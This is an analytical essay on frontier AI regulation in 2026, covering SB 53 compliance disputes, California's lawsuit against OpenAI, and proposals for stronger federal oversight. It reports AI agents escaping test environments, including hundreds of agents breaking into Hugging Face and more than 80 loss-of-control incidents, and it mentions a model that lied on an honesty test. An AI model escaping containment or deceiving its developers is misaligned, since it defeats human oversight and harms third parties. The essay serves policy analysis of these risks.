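One million dollars is a small sum for the companies concerned. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic's yearly revenue was approaching $20 billion. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $600 million.

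The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026, over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk, which the group said should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI replied that it required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless called its framework's wording "ambiguous", and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

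OpenAI may have been right about what it meant. But Gallagher, whose essay draws on the Midas Project's own investigations, notes that the company had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. So the safeguards, as OpenAI read them, depended on a test it couldn't reliably carry out.

The September allegation is simpler. In the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model in several risk categories and assign it a tier in each. The Midas Project searched the reports on three later releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) and found no tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it is "confident" it complies with SB 53. The company had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach.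 It describes the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

This answer is fairly good for hacking. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the older framework, and that rating closely matches Tier 3 in the newer one, so a reader can work out the tier. The answer is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't include an assessment of that risk. Loss of control was also the risk that had caused OpenAI the most trouble that summer.

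OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. In that case, it would have kept its promise to assess the models, and the dispute would be about whether its published summaries included enough. An investigator could settle this by asking for the dated internal assessments. Outsiders can't get them, so the group's evidence is enough to justify an investigation but not to prove a violation.

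If the allegation is correct, a court would still have to decide how to count the violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if the four categories counted separately for each release.

California has not publicly said whether it accepts the Midas Project's reading. In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds only that the department was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly.

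### California sues under older laws

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state had earlier said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older and broader laws. One prohibits unfair business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, activities that unreasonably harm or endanger the public.

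These laws let the state ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which it can barely do under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

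The state's complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, since an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website is very different from one attacking another company. A developer that watches its models closely will also count more incidents than one that doesn't.

Bonta's office says it couldn't find out more because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, it is a good argument for giving regulators clear rights to information before an incident. The AI Office can fine a developer that withholds information, while California's Attorney General may have to go to court over each document.

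In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI company has identified. The response has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's. But if the whole industry tests dangerous models in environments they can escape, that is a reason to sue the other companies too.

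The state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the risky activities. The order matters more, because a judge could require specific precautions that SB 53 doesn't mention. But judges are not experts in containing AI agents, and a lawsuit can take years. By the time a judge rules, OpenAI may be using different models and test environments.

California has also used its authority over charities. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, Attorney General Bonta's office negotiated concessions that it said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Its authority over charities gave the state influence over OpenAI that it may not have over a company with no charitable assets.

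### Does keeping its own rules make a company safe?

The case for laws like SB 53 depends partly on the idea that a company that follows its own safety rules will be reasonably safe. That is true only if the rules are good, but each company writes its own. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

The law may encourage developers to write worse rules for themselves. Suppose one developer makes 50 promises that outsiders can check and another makes 5, and each has a 2% chance of breaking any given promise in a year. The first has a 64% chance of breaking at least one, and the second has a 10% chance. The more careful developer is far more likely to end up in court because it promised more.

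Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that companies promise less in documents written to satisfy a law. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where breaking one would be less likely to lead to a penalty.

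Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure came from the commercial cost of slowing down, which shows that strict promises are hard to keep in a competitive market, even without SB 53.

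xAI, which developed the earlier Grok models, had a similar problem before the law applied. In August 2025, it promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because the promise included a number. If xAI had promised only to consider honesty carefully, nobody could have caught it.

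A $1 million fine alone is probably too small to change how a company with billions in revenue writes its policies, which is one reply to the charge that SB 53 rewards vagueness. But a public investigation could also hurt the company, and other plaintiffs could use a proven violation against it.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, gives the common reply that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, so leaving the content to companies is a strength. Gallagher accepts that officials shouldn't write the technical details but thinks companies shouldn't write them alone either. US financial auditing offers a third option, in which an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing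 private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

The comparison with accounting only partly holds, because accountants mostly agree on what cash is and can count it, while AI developers still disagree about how to measure whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. Private regulators that compete for clients might also be lenient to win them, so the government would have to check their work closely.

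California could act sooner by being stricter about what counts as an adequate framework. In *Trust but Verify*, their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the required level of detail among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. A framework too vague to check produces very little evidence, so their reasoning implies that the state should require detail. They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, another to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the group, to OpenAI.

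EU law already discourages vague frameworks, because a company that signed the EU's code of practice has less evidence of compliance to show the AI Office if its framework makes no specific promises. OpenAI wrote one framework for both California and the EU, so the stricter regulator's requirements may also improve the framework the other regulator receives.

Even so, the office largely judges developers against criteria they set themselves, an objection Martino Lena (2026) raises in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Some of these criteria look technical but involve a choice about which mistakes to risk. For example, when OpenAI tested what Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have completed the task. This risks overstating the model's abilities, which is usually the safer mistake. Another developer might count refusals as failures and report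 a lower score for an equally dangerous model.

Martino Lena proposes that the office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices. Developers would remain free to choose, but the office would require them to explain what they chose and why. This would help most with comparisons, because an official could see at once that two companies had counted refusals differently. The official wouldn't know from the explanations which company was right, so the office would still need people able to judge them.

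### The dispute over stronger powers

Some of the companies subject to these laws now say they want stricter ones. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once lobbied against, so that developers would have to monitor models still in training or testing for serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover the September escape, even though OpenAI thought the escape serious enough to stop training.

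In June, OpenAI proposed a national system in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, whose principles include independent oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes one part of the proposal as "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would write the existing state laws into federal law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

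A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was more cautious. After Politico published it in October, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

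Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, because the June order against two of its models came without an explanation and a judge might have demanded one. But it is very hard to prove that a danger is "imminent" or "catastrophic". After the Hugging Face break-in, the government would probably have failed to prove either, since the attack was over and nobody had been hurt. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so officials might need months of investigation to prove a danger that they have to stop within days.

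A company's own warnings could fill this gap. For instance, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it provided much of the evidence the government would need in court. But if such a rating could lead to a ban, companies would be more reluctant to give one, and the law would again discourage clear statements about risk.

A better arrangement might let the government block a model for two weeks on reasonable suspicion, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. Officials could act before the harm occurred, and a company blocked by mistake would lose days instead of months. The EU's approach is closer to this, since the Commission can require a developer to restrict a model and the developer can then challenge the decision in court.

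David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the opposite criticism, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios' *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The term refers to companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Sacks and the safety advocates were criticising different documents, so both could be right.

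OpenAI has asked California for more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says new monitoring duties would require staff, technology and committees, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had used much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Kimura thinks the rules could both protect OpenAI from competition and be necessary.

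A company's motive for supporting a rule seems to be weak evidence of whether the rule is good. It matters more whom the rule would burden. SB 53's heaviest duties already exempt small companies, so extending those duties to training would not burden a start-up until it became large. Amodei's proposed waiting period would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture applies better to requiring evaluators inside every company, because Anthropic already has them and its competitors would have to start from scratch. Congress could reduce that advantage by exempting smaller developers and funding the evaluators with a levy on the largest ones.
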